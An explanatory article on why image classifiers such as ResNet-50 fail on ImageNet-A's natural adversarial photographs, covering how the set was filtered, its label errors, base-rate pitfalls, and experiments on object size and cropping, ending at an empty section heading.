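# Why image classifiers fail on naturally occurring adversarial photographs

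## How an image classifier works and what a natural adversarial photograph is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks one label for it from a fixed list. A natural adversarial photograph is an ordinary, unedited photograph that people can label but image classifiers get wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced the term in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), together with ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 such photographs gathered from iNaturalist, Flickr and similar sites. The set covers 200 kinds of animal, object and scene. Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or better on normal test photographs of the same kinds, but DenseNet-121, a standard network of the time, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A.

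Most explanations of that gap turn on details of how a classifier gets from pixels to a label.

### From pixels to a label

The classifiers in this research mostly learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard version, which has 1,000 classes, including volcanoes and 120 breeds of dog. It contains 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation photographs that researchers keep out of training and use for testing. The organisers searched for each class name on image search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that the object was somewhere in the picture. Each photograph has one label.

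ImageNet gives each picture one label, which is sometimes wrong or incomplete. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the pictures had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 classes. The original label usually reflects the search query that found the picture, which may not match what a viewer notices first. Some of the errors counted on ImageNet are therefore due to the labels.

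ResNet-50 is a convenient example because Hendrycks and colleagues used it to select ImageNet-A. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as the 50-layer member of a family of networks. Its input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. The first layer slides 64 filters, each 7 pixels square, across the image. A filter gives a high value wherever the patch beneath it matches its pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, so it can detect that pattern anywhere in the image. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they detect combinations of simpler patterns. The grid of outputs shrinks from 112 positions a side to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. The final grid has 2,048 numbers, called features, at each of its 49 positions.

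The step from features to an answer is short enough to write down. Let $f_{ik}$ be feature $k$ at position $i$. The network averages each feature over the 49 positions, multiplies each average by a learned weight $w_{ck}$ for class $c$, and adds up the products with a constant $b_c$ to get that class's score $z_c$. A function known as softmax then turns the 1,000 scores into confidences $p_c$ that sum to one:

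$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{ck}\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} f_{ik}\right), \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

A class whose score is 2 points higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the confidence. The confidences always sum to one, so a photograph of something outside the classifier's list of classes still gets a top class, sometimes with high confidence.

The averaging counts all 49 positions equally, whether they cover the object or background such as grass, sky or a kitchen counter. Russakovsky and colleagues found that in the average ImageNet class, the object fills 35.8% of the picture.

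Training sets the weights. Kaiming He and colleagues fed the network 256 photographs at a time, adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the error on those photographs, and repeated this up to 600,000 times, or roughly 120 passes through the collection. The label is the only guidance in this process, so if a patch of lawn helps to raise the confidence in the right class, training strengthens the weights that respond to lawn as readily as those that respond to the animal standing on it.

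The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the labelled one. For ImageNet-A, the convention is to compare only the scores for the set's 200 classes and ignore the model's other 800 outputs, as *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) describes. Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%.

### The standard crop

Photographs vary in shape, but the network takes a square of 224 by 224 pixels. The standard preparation resizes the photograph until its shorter side measures 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 by 224. This discards about 43% of the area of a 4:3 picture and about half of a 3:2 picture. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trace the procedure to AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the modern run of ImageNet records, and note that it takes advantage of the fact that objects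 in ImageNet photographs tend to be in the middle. *FAVE* (2026), which proposes a more flexible way of feeding images to a network, still uses 224 pixels on ImageNet because its baselines do.

During training, Kaiming He and colleagues resized each photograph at random so that its shorter side was between 256 and 480 pixels, then cropped a 224-pixel square from a random position. The label stayed the same whichever square they cropped. At the larger sizes, the square may contain only a small part of the object, or mostly background.

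### Convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP

ResNet-50, AlexNet, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over their input. A vision transformer has no sliding filters after the first step. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a transformer that cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 pixels wide, and processes the sequence of patches the way a language model processes words. Every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter covers a small neighbourhood. But the transformer must learn from data the spatial regularities that convolution builds in. Trained on ImageNet alone, these early transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and they caught up only with 14 million to 300 million training images.

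OpenAI trained CLIP to match images from the web with their captions. To classify a picture with such a model, the user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a goose" for each class, and the model picks the phrase whose internal representation is closest to the picture's (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*). It needs no training on the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

Taesiri and colleagues ran six models on both collections with the standard crop.

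| Model | Type | ImageNet top-1 (%) | ImageNet-A top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | convolutional | 56.16 | 1.75 |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 71.37 | 2.69 |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 69.45 | 1.37 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 75.75 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B/32 | vision transformer | 75.75 | 9.64 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | transformer trained on captions | 75.03 | 71.28 |

ResNet-50 does worse than chance on ImageNet-A because Hendrycks and colleagues removed the photographs that their ResNet-50s classified correctly. (Taesiri and colleagues give its accuracy as 0.09% elsewhere in the same paper, a negligible difference.) The models in the bottom three rows score within a percentage point of one another on ImageNet but far apart on ImageNet-A, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to ImageNet-A accuracy. The table doesn't show why CLIP does so much better, because CLIP differs from the other models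 in both its training data and its training task, and is also a larger network than ViT-B/32.

### What a saliency map shows

To find which part of a photograph produced a wrong label, researchers often use a saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. The usual method is Grad-CAM. For a chosen class, it calculates how sensitive the score is to a small change in each of the 2,048 features, then uses those sensitivities as weights to sum the features at each of the 49 positions. It sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the 7 by 7 result to cover the photograph. In ResNet-50 the sensitivities are proportional to the weights $w_{ck}$ in the formula above, so the map shows how much each position added to the class score. The map is coarse because each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

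This kind of map shows which parts of an image contributed to a score, but not what would change the score. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "hummingbird" and the map glows over a garden feeder. Painting out the feeder might not change the label, because the remaining positions might also raise the "hummingbird" score. The map also doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the feeder's colour, outline or surface. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) gives the example of two face classifiers, one for pointy noses and one for big noses. Their maps both light up over the nose and look the same, but changes that raise one classifier's score tend to lower the other's.

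*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a mathematical version of the complaint. It shows that, for a widely used family of attribution methods, infinitely many pairs of models share an attribution yet respond in arbitrarily different ways when the input changes. The theorem does not strictly apply to Grad-CAM, which falls outside that family because it drops negative contributions, but nothing in Grad-CAM's construction avoids the problem. A map also covers only the test image, so it cannot show how the training photographs led the model to count a feeder towards "hummingbird". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes this limitation of attribution methods in general.

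### What the photographs look like

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described the classifiers' errors. Classifiers labelled hummingbird feeders "hummingbird" and snow "shovel". They labelled a swimming American alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel depending on the picture, and in one sequence the label jumped between unrelated classes from frame to frame. People find most of these photographs easy to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90%, but this estimate is for the graduate students who built the set and had memorised its classes. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of the set's 7,500 labels are wrong, assuming that the two large models they used as a cross-check are as reliable on these photographs as on ImageNet.

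A natural adversarial photograph is unaltered, whereas an adversarial image in the older sense has pixel changes that an attacker computed to cause an error and that are too faint for people to notice.

Hummingbird feeders and snow are spurious cues, which are image features that occur with a class in the training data but aren't part of the object. A common example, also used by Hendrycks and colleagues, is the green pasture behind a cow. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. For example, the rule "if there is pasture, answer cow" fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. (The "shortcut connections" in ResNets are unrelated; they are connections that skip layers.) A shortcut can also use a feature of the object itself. A rule that recognised dragonflies by one body colour would use no spurious cue but would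 still fail on a dragonfly of another colour.

Some photographs may be hard because they show something uncommon. The long tail consists of the many objects, appearances and settings that each occur only a few times in the training data. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so its tail lies mostly within classes, in unusual poses, settings and versions of familiar things. For example, Volkov and colleagues marked only 410 of 31,448 single-label pictures in the validation set as showing a toy, a drawing or some other artificial version of the labelled object. A network trained on few such pictures can fail on them even when no cue misleads it.

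### Three kinds of evidence

The evidence for what caused an error varies considerably in strength. The weakest kind comes from looking at the errors, perhaps with saliency maps, and describing what they have in common. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of failures is this kind of evidence. It is a good source of hypotheses, but a photograph has many properties, and the viewer picks the one that seems to explain the mistake. Looking only at errors also doesn't show how many photographs of shovels in snow the network classified correctly.

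Researchers can also use correlation, labelling a whole set of images for some property and comparing error rates with and without it. This tells them more than inspection does because it counts successes as well as failures. On the 410 toys and drawings, EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, scored 79.0%, against 88.8% on all single-label pictures. GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, dropped only from 77.9% to 75.6%. But correlation cannot separate the effect of the labelled property from the effects of other properties that occur with it. Toys, for example, may have different backgrounds or belong to harder classes.

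The best evidence about why a classifier fails comes from changing one property of an image and checking whether the answer changes. Hendrycks and colleagues show a picture that a classifier confidently labels "banana" but gets right in recoloured versions, so colour made the difference for that picture. It takes many images to find out how often colour matters. These changes also often affect more than the intended property. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds caused errors, so they cropped ImageNet-A photographs down to the object. Cropping removes the background, but resizing the crop to fill the 224-pixel square also enlarges the object, so either change could explain a better score.

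## How ImageNet-A was collected and what its errors can show

Many explanations of why classifiers misread ordinary photographs take their examples from ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues built the set by collecting photographs that classifiers got wrong, then filtering them by rule and by hand. The number of errors on the final 7,500 photographs therefore depends on these choices as well as on the classifiers.

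### From downloads to 7,500 photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues began by choosing 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two of them would be a glaring mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. Taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier would be forgivable. They left out rare classes such as snow leopard, classes that had changed a lot since 2012 such as iPod, vague ones such as spiral, and ones that often serve as a backdrop, such as valley. They also thinned out groups of overlapping classes, keeping bee but dropping honeycomb, bee house and bee eater.

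The photographs for each class came from iNaturalist, where users post and identify animals, from Flickr, and from the search engine DuckDuckGo. Users' labels and tags supplied the provisional class. ImageNet's test images would not have been enough, because the next step would have removed every image in some classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs in ImageNet-A by adversarial filtering, which means deleting every example that a chosen model gets right. They used two ResNet-50s, both trained on ImageNet and one trained further on ImageNet-A's 200 classes alone. Each network labelled ten crops of every photograph. The team deleted a photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the true class more than 15% confidence.

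Many of the remaining photographs showed the same mistake, and confusion between Persian cat and lynx was especially common. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted variety, so they allowed at most 15 photographs for each confusion. Finally, the graduate students picked clear pictures from the shortlist that showed only one class. The manual work on ImageNet-A and a companion set took several months.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the numbers for dragonflies.

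| Stage | Photographs left | Share of previous stage | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | | 100% |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| After the cap on each confusion | 1,452 | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| Picked by hand | 80 | 5.5% | 0.1% |

About one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly photographs made it into ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues say that with more time they could have picked hundreds more hard ones beyond the 80 they chose.

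The 11% of dragonfly photographs that passed the filter is not ResNet-50's error rate on dragonflies. A single network classifying a single crop of each photograph would have made more mistakes, because the filter deleted any photograph that either network got right even once in ten tries. But users had presumably mislabelled some of the 8,925 photographs that passed, which would inflate the 11%.

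The cap removed 7,473 of the 8,925 survivors, all repeats of a mistake already on the shortlist 15 times. If the networks gave one wrong label to 1,000 dragonflies and another to 15, the two mistakes would count equally on the shortlist. The remaining 1,452 photographs must cover at least 97 different wrong labels, about half of the 199 possible labels. ImageNet-A is therefore good for showing how many kinds of mistake ResNet-50 makes, but it can't show which kinds are common.

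### How far the photographs are from ImageNet, and how hard they are for people

To check how different the new photographs were, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance. This measure runs two collections of images through a standard network, summarises the features of each collection by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and compares the summaries:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

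The Fréchet Inception Distance between two image collections is zero when their features have the same mean and covariance. It is about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. ImageNet-A is 50.40 from the validation set and about 50.25 from the test set. The gap is large, but a single number can't separate the effects of backgrounds, object sizes, camera quality and the mix of classes. If the comparison set kept all 1,000 of its classes, some of the distance comes from ImageNet-A having only 200.

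The 90% estimate of human accuracy on ImageNet-A is for the people who made the set. Li and colleagues ran a small test with outsiders on a harder subset. They took the ImageNet-A photographs that ResNet-50 still got wrong after cropping, dropped those with very small objects, and cropped the remaining 3,286 so that the object filled a normal share of the frame. Four volunteers practised on 600 ImageNet photographs, and two of them failed a qualifying test on ordinary validation images. The other two labelled 600 pictures from the subset and scored 79.5% and 76.7%. Both failed to recognise the same 47 pictures, about 8% of the 600.

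The best classifier that Li and colleagues tested scored 49.6% on the full subset, far below people. But some of the photographs that are hardest for classifiers are not easy for people either, and Li and colleagues found that the classifiers also did worse on the pictures that the volunteers missed.

### The failure types that Hendrycks and colleagues describe

In some of the errors that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the classifier seems to apply a label too broadly. It may label various metal objects "sundial", or any thin lines that radiate from a point "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders). It may also mistake tricycles for bicycles, and digital clocks for keyboards or calculators. Other errors, as in their dragonfly examples, seem to come from relying too much on colour and texture.

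A third group involves things that often appear near an object. Besides the hummingbird feeders and the snow, Hendrycks and colleagues note that classifiers associate wood with nails, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Some predictions change erratically, as with the swimming alligator.

These impressions come from viewing the candidate pictures, before the students had chosen the final ones, so the mix of mistakes in the published set may be different. Hendrycks and colleagues give no count for any type. Some of the mistakes could not occur under the set's scoring, because keyboards and calculators are not among its 200 classes.

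Hendrycks and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on how varied the errors are. They trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 30 photographs per class, and its accuracy on the other 20% stayed below 2%. If a few simple mistakes had caused most of the failures, training on thousands of correctly labeled examples might have fixed them. But 30 photographs per class is little to learn from, and the cap had already removed most of the repetition that the network could have exploited.

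### Why a set of failures has no base rates

Take the claim that snow leads classifiers to answer "shovel". To test it, a researcher needs to know how often classifiers fail on photographs with snow, $P(F \mid S)$, and how often they fail without it. Going through ImageNet-A gives something else, the share of failures that contain snow, $P(S \mid F)$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(F \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(S)}$$

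The filter deleted the successes, so the set can't be used to calculate the overall failure rate $P(F)$ or the overall frequency of snow $P(S)$. Suppose that 10% of the failures contain snow. If 10% of all the downloads also contained snow, then $P(F \mid S)$ equals $P(F)$ and snow made no difference. If only 1% did, then $P(F \mid S)$ is ten times $P(F)$. The set would look the same in both cases. Even $P(S \mid F)$ is unreliable, because the cap and the hand selection changed the proportions.

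Filtering also favours the explanation that misleading backgrounds cause classifiers' errors. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered partly to remove photographs that a classifier can label correctly using a simple spurious cue. This removed photographs whose cues suggested the right class but kept those whose cues suggested a wrong one, so misleading backgrounds would be plentiful in ImageNet-A even if they were rare among photographs in general.

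Comparing the ImageNet-A photographs that a newer model gets right with those it gets wrong can mislead researchers about what causes errors, because the set contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Suppose that small objects and misleading backgrounds both cause errors and are unrelated among photographs in general. A photograph of a large, clear object gets into ImageNet-A only if something else makes it difficult, and that will often be the background. Large objects in the set will therefore tend to have misleading backgrounds, and comparing them with small objects there would underestimate how much size matters. Researchers can avoid this problem by using unfiltered photographs, or by changing one property of a photograph and leaving the rest alone.

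### The bend at ResNet-50's accuracy

The set's difficulty depends on the model used to filter it. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, which played no part in choosing the photographs, and it got 2.17% of them right, or about 163. Their much smaller ResNet-18 got 1.15%, and their much deeper ResNet-152 got 6.05%. The photographs are therefore hard for networks other than the two used to choose them, but some of these networks do noticeably better than others.

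In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared the accuracy of 204 ImageNet models on ImageNet and on other test sets. On most test sets of new, unfiltered photographs, a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts its accuracy on the new set very well. When both accuracies are plotted on a logit scale, which stretches out values near 0% and 100%, the models fall close to a straight line. The fit is nearly perfect for ImageNetV2, which repeats the original ImageNet collection procedure ($r^2 = 1.00$), and close for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes ($r^2 = 0.95$).

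Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

The filter probably explains most of this. It removed the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, which include most of those a weaker network can classify. A stronger network gets some of ResNet-50's failures right, and because the set contains only those failures, a modest improvement looks very large.

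The bend matters for anyone who uses ImageNet-A to judge a remedy. Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is its accuracy on ImageNet, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and $\beta$ is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$ reach on those photographs. A model has extra robustness only if it beats that trend. On the steep part of the ImageNet-A curve, a network that improves by 2 points on ImageNet should gain 16 points or more on ImageNet-A without any special resistance to odd photographs. A rise from 10% to 26% may look like a breakthrough and still be exactly on trend.

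Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder test, and may produce one that is hard only for existing models. They point to Swag, a text-based test of commonsense reasoning whose makers used similar filtering. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, Google's language model BERT scored 86%.

Scores on ImageNet-A have also risen, though more slowly. With no training on ImageNet's labels, the image model EVA-CLIP-18B classifies 87.3% of the set correctly and the much smaller Seed-ViT 85.5%, according to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). A small CLIP model, also without that training, reaches about 45% in *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026). The highest score on HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Imagenet A*, a leaderboard that gathers results from papers, is 94.17%,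 from a 2022 model that averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks.

### Faulty photographs

At scores like these, mistakes in the dataset begin to matter. Li and colleagues found some while preparing their cropping experiment, in which ten volunteers, each assigned 20 classes, drew boxes around the labelled objects. They dropped 127 pictures, or 1.69% of the set, and kept 7,373.

Some of the dropped pictures showed objects from several classes, such as a pug next to a Rottweiler, or a pug with a basketball. In others, the volunteers couldn't recognise the object even though they knew the label. A few labels were wrong. One photograph labelled "ambulance" has no ambulance in it, a plate of food labelled "pretzel" has no pretzel, and a picture labelled "cucumber" shows a pair of eyeshades.

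The volunteers' count of 127 is probably too low. They knew the label before they looked, which makes it easier to accept a doubtful picture, and their job was to draw boxes. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 labels are wrong, which would be 5.8% of the set.

Keeping only the photographs a classifier gets wrong tends to collect mislabeled ones, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. If 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly labels had been wrong, nearly all of those 814 photographs would have passed the ResNet-50 filter and made up about 9% of the photographs that remained. Students checked the photographs by hand to catch such mistakes, but they evidently missed some.

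Faulty labels hardly mattered for the networks of 2019, which got a few per cent right, but they matter a good deal for anyone studying the errors of a strong model today. Seed-ViT misses about 1,090 of the 7,500 photographs. If Volkov and colleagues are right about the faulty labels and the model disagrees with all of them, about 40% of its apparent errors are errors in the set. A classifier that named every object correctly would score at most 94.2%, which is about the top score on the leaderboard. Researchers may therefore learn little about vision from the remaining failures of the best models until someone relabels the pictures.

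### A similar collection for object detectors

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to object detectors, which draw and label a box around each object in a picture. The detectors had been trained on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with 80 categories of everyday object. The new photographs came from OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million pictures with boxes for 600 categories.

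"Natural Adversarial Objects" used a detector called EfficientDet-D7 to search OpenImages for pictures where the detector, with more than 80% confidence, either drew a box that matched none in OpenImages or put the wrong label on a correctly placed box. The search found 43,860 pictures. Five people then checked each one and voted on whether the OpenImages label was right and the object easy to see, with no blur, obstruction, drawings or billboards. This left 7,934 photographs, or 18.1%. Other annotators then boxed every object that belonged to the detector's 80 categories, 9,943 in total.

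Lau and colleagues required high confidence in a wrong class, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues required low confidence in the right class for ImageNet-A. The Lau set therefore contains confident mistakes, such as a shark that the detector labels an airplane or a coin that it labels a clock.

The usual score for detectors is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector finds objects, places boxes around them and labels them. EfficientDet-D7 scores 53.4 on MSCOCO's validation photographs and 13.6 on the new set, a fall of 74.5%. Part of the fall comes from objects outside the 80 categories, such as sharks, because any confident label the detector gives them counts as a mistake. When Lau and colleagues stopped counting these mistakes, the score rose to 26.6, recovering about a third of the loss.

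Here, too, the difficulty seems to depend on the model used to select the photographs. EfficientDet-D4, a smaller version of the same detector, scores lower on MSCOCO (49.3) but higher on the new set (15.0). Still, the photographs are hard for detectors of other designs. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, falls from 21.2 on MSCOCO to 13.5 on the new set.

Lau and colleagues also tested what the detectors respond to. Using Mask R-CNN, another detector, they cut out the most confidently detected object in each picture and pasted it onto six other backgrounds, including a forest, a beach and an underwater scene. On average, the detector's confidence changed little, both for these photographs and for ordinary ones. When they swapped random patches inside an object's box, leaving its outline barely recognisable, EfficientDet-D7's confidence fell only modestly, and it still called one rearranged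 shark an airplane. Surroundings therefore seem to matter less for detectors than Hendrycks and colleagues suspected they do for classifiers, probably because detectors learn from boxes that mark where the object is, while a classifier gets one label for the whole picture.

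## Small and off-centre objects

A classifier has to find the object in a photograph without being told where it is, and in ImageNet-A the object is often small. Li and colleagues compared photographs of red foxes and stingrays in ImageNet and ImageNet-A and found that the animals often took up much less of the frame in ImageNet-A. They found the same pattern in other classes.

### From the photograph to the final grid

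A lizard that covers 1% of a 4:3 photograph is about 30 pixels wide and tall after standard preprocessing shrinks the photograph to 341 by 256 pixels, whatever its original resolution. That is about the size of one of the 49 cells in ResNet-50's final grid. The central crop then removes about a sixth of the frame from each side, so a lizard entirely within either strip never reaches the network.

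Many of the objects are small, judging by the boxes that Li and colleagues' volunteers drew around them. When the whole photograph is scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, the object's longer side is 56 pixels or less in 41% of the pictures and 28 pixels or less in 13%. In ImageNet itself, the average object fills 35.8% of the picture according to Russakovsky and colleagues, and about half of it according to *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025).

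A small object also has to compete with its surroundings when the network averages its features. Let $s_{ci}$ be the score that class $c$ would get from position $i$ of the grid alone:

$$s_{ci} = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{ck} f_{ik}, \qquad z_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} s_{ci}$$

The second equation is ResNet-50's score formula with its terms rearranged. The score for the whole photograph is the mean of 49 local scores. Karjauv (2026) uses this in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* to explain some of the errors on ImageNet-A.

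Suppose the object covers $m$ cells, and in each of them the right class leads some wrong class by $a$ points. In the other $49-m$ cells, the wrong class leads by $d$ points. The right class wins only if

$$m\,a > (49-m)\,d$$

An object of average ImageNet size covers about 18 cells, so its lead has to be about 1.7 times the lead in the surroundings. The required ratio rises to 11 for an object that covers four cells and to 48 for an object in one cell. Real cells are not this independent, because each one also depends on pixels outside its own block.

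The equation also suggests a way to test a network without retraining it, by applying its last step to each cell separately and seeing which class scores highest. Karjauv did this with a ResNet-50 trained with a better procedure than the original. It classified 7.2% of ImageNet-A correctly in the usual way, but in 38.9% of the photographs the right class scored highest in at least one cell. For MaxViT, which combines convolution with a transformer's attention, the figures were 23.3% and 56.9%.

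These second figures are generous because the network gets one guess per cell. Random guessing in 49 cells would find the right class in about 5% of photographs with 1,000 classes, and in about 22% with 200. But 38.9% is well above both, so the network often detects the object in at least one cell and then gets the wrong answer when the cells are averaged. In the other 61% of photographs, no cell ranked the right class first, and a better way of combining the cells would probably not have helped much.

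### Size and position in unfiltered photographs

Filtering makes ImageNet-A poorly suited to measuring how much object size matters, so Fatima and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet validation photographs. They cut out the box around each object, used a program to fill the hole with plausible background, and pasted the object back at one of three sizes. They placed it in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or one from another photograph. The ResNet-50 they tested scores 76.13% on the unaltered photographs.

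| Side of the pasted object (pixels, of 224) | Own background, centre (%) | Own background, corner (%) | Other background, centre (%) | Other background, corner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 65.87 | 64.16 | 46.58 | 46.57 |
| 84 | 56.46 | 52.47 | 28.44 | 27.37 |
| 56 | 38.62 | 32.53 | 8.71 | 7.03 |

Halving the side of the object from 112 to 56 pixels lowers accuracy by 27 points when the object stays on its own background. Moving it to the corner lowers accuracy by 2 points at the larger size and 6 at the smaller, so size matters much more than position. When the background comes from another photograph, shrinking the object lowers accuracy by 38 points. The averaging argument predicts this larger drop, because a smaller object leaves more background, and that background favours other classes.

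A pasted square looks artificial, and squeezing a long object into a square presumably distorts it, which may be why accuracy on even the largest objects is 10 points below that on the unaltered photographs. But these defects are similar at every size, so they can't explain most of the drop. A ResNet-50 with heavier data augmentation was more sensitive to position. With 56-pixel objects on their own backgrounds, it scored 49.14% when they were in the centre and 38.47% when they were in the corner.

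### Cropping ImageNet-A to the object

Li and colleagues tested the effect of framing on ImageNet-A in two ways. First, they cropped each photograph to the box a volunteer had drawn and gave the crop to networks that had been trained on ImageNet and received no further training.

In the second, a detector found the object. They trained Faster R-CNN on the 110,664 ImageNet photographs that have bounding boxes and belong to ImageNet-A's 200 classes, then labelled each test photograph with the class of its most confident box. They lacked the resources to train a detector around EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, so they used a ResNeXt-101 detector to propose 20 boxes per photograph and had EfficientNet-B7 classify each one. The version marked AdvProp was also trained on adversarial images.

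| Network | Whole photograph, usual input size (%) | Whole photograph, 800 × 600 (%) | With detector (%) | Cropped by hand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 3.91 | 10.23 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 7.43 | 22.31 | 34.80 |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17 | 15.32 | 22.17 | 38.03 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | | 45.74 | 49.29 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73 | | 53.95 | 59.63 |

The usual input size is 224 by 224 pixels, except for EfficientNet-B7, which takes 600 by 600 for whole photographs and took 400 by 400 for the hand crops.

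Cropping helps every network. ResNet-50's gain is hard to interpret because the filter kept only photographs it got wrong, so it started at zero and almost any new view would give it a chance to get some right. The other networks played no part in choosing the photographs and gained between 11 and 29 points.

The detector's input was larger than the classifier's, so the jump from 5.85% to 22.31% for ResNeXt-101 overstates how much finding the object helps. A fairer comparison is with the same classifier after Li and colleagues had trained it further at 800 by 600 pixels. It scored 7.43%, about 15 points below the detector. The detector also had the advantages of learning from bounding boxes and having to tell only 200 classes apart.

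The hand crops do better than the detector crops in every row. The volunteers knew the label when they drew the boxes, so their crops also identify which object in the picture the label refers to. A classifier in ordinary use doesn't have that information, so the detector column is closer to what it could achieve.

### Removing the surroundings or enlarging the object

Li and colleagues designed a control to separate the effect of removing the surroundings from the effect of enlarging the object. ResNet-50 averages over its final grid, so it accepts squares of 112, 56, 28 or 14 pixels as well as 224. They measured each object in the photograph scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, then gave the network the crop in the smallest of these squares that would hold it. For example, an object of 107 by 73 pixels went in as a square of 112. This removed the surroundings but kept the object at roughly the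 size it had in the full photograph. They then repeated the test with squares twice as large.

| Longer side of the object in the full photograph (pixels) | Photographs | Accuracy at about the same size (%) | Accuracy at double the size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113–224 | 2,140 | 11.92 | 13.83 |
| 57–112 | 2,213 | 23.77 | 30.95 |
| 29–56 | 2,034 | 19.71 | 37.61 |
| 15–28 | 868 | 7.60 | 27.53 |
| 8–14 | 118 | 0.85 | 6.78 |
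| All | 7,373 | 16.94 | 27.03 |

Cropping out the surroundings while holding object size roughly constant raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 16.94%. Enlarging every crop to 224 pixels raised it to 25.17%. On these figures, removing the surroundings accounts for about two thirds of the gain and enlargement for the remaining 8 points. In the run at double size, enlargement accounts for 10 of 27 points.

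The two-thirds figure is rough. Rounding up to the next square stretches some objects to nearly twice their length, so the control includes some enlargement and overstates the effect of the surroundings. But a crop of 28 pixels leaves the network with a single cell in its final grid, and a network trained on squares of 224 pixels may do badly on such input for reasons unrelated to the object, which would understate the effect.

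Extra pixels also help much more once the surroundings are removed. Enlarging the whole photograph to 800 by 600 pixels brought ResNet-50's accuracy to only 3.91%, even after extra training at that size.

In *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026), cropping video frames to the animal improved classification more than raising the frame resolution did. But painting the remaining background grey lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, by 8.9% for a ResNet-18 and 1.0% for the larger of two vision transformers. The networks rarely see grey backgrounds, so removing a background can also reduce accuracy.

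In Li and colleagues' control, classifiers do worse on the largest objects, in the top row, than on those in the next two rows. This is probably an effect of the filter, since the large objects in ImageNet-A are hard to classify for some other reason that cropping doesn't remove.

### Trying 324 crops

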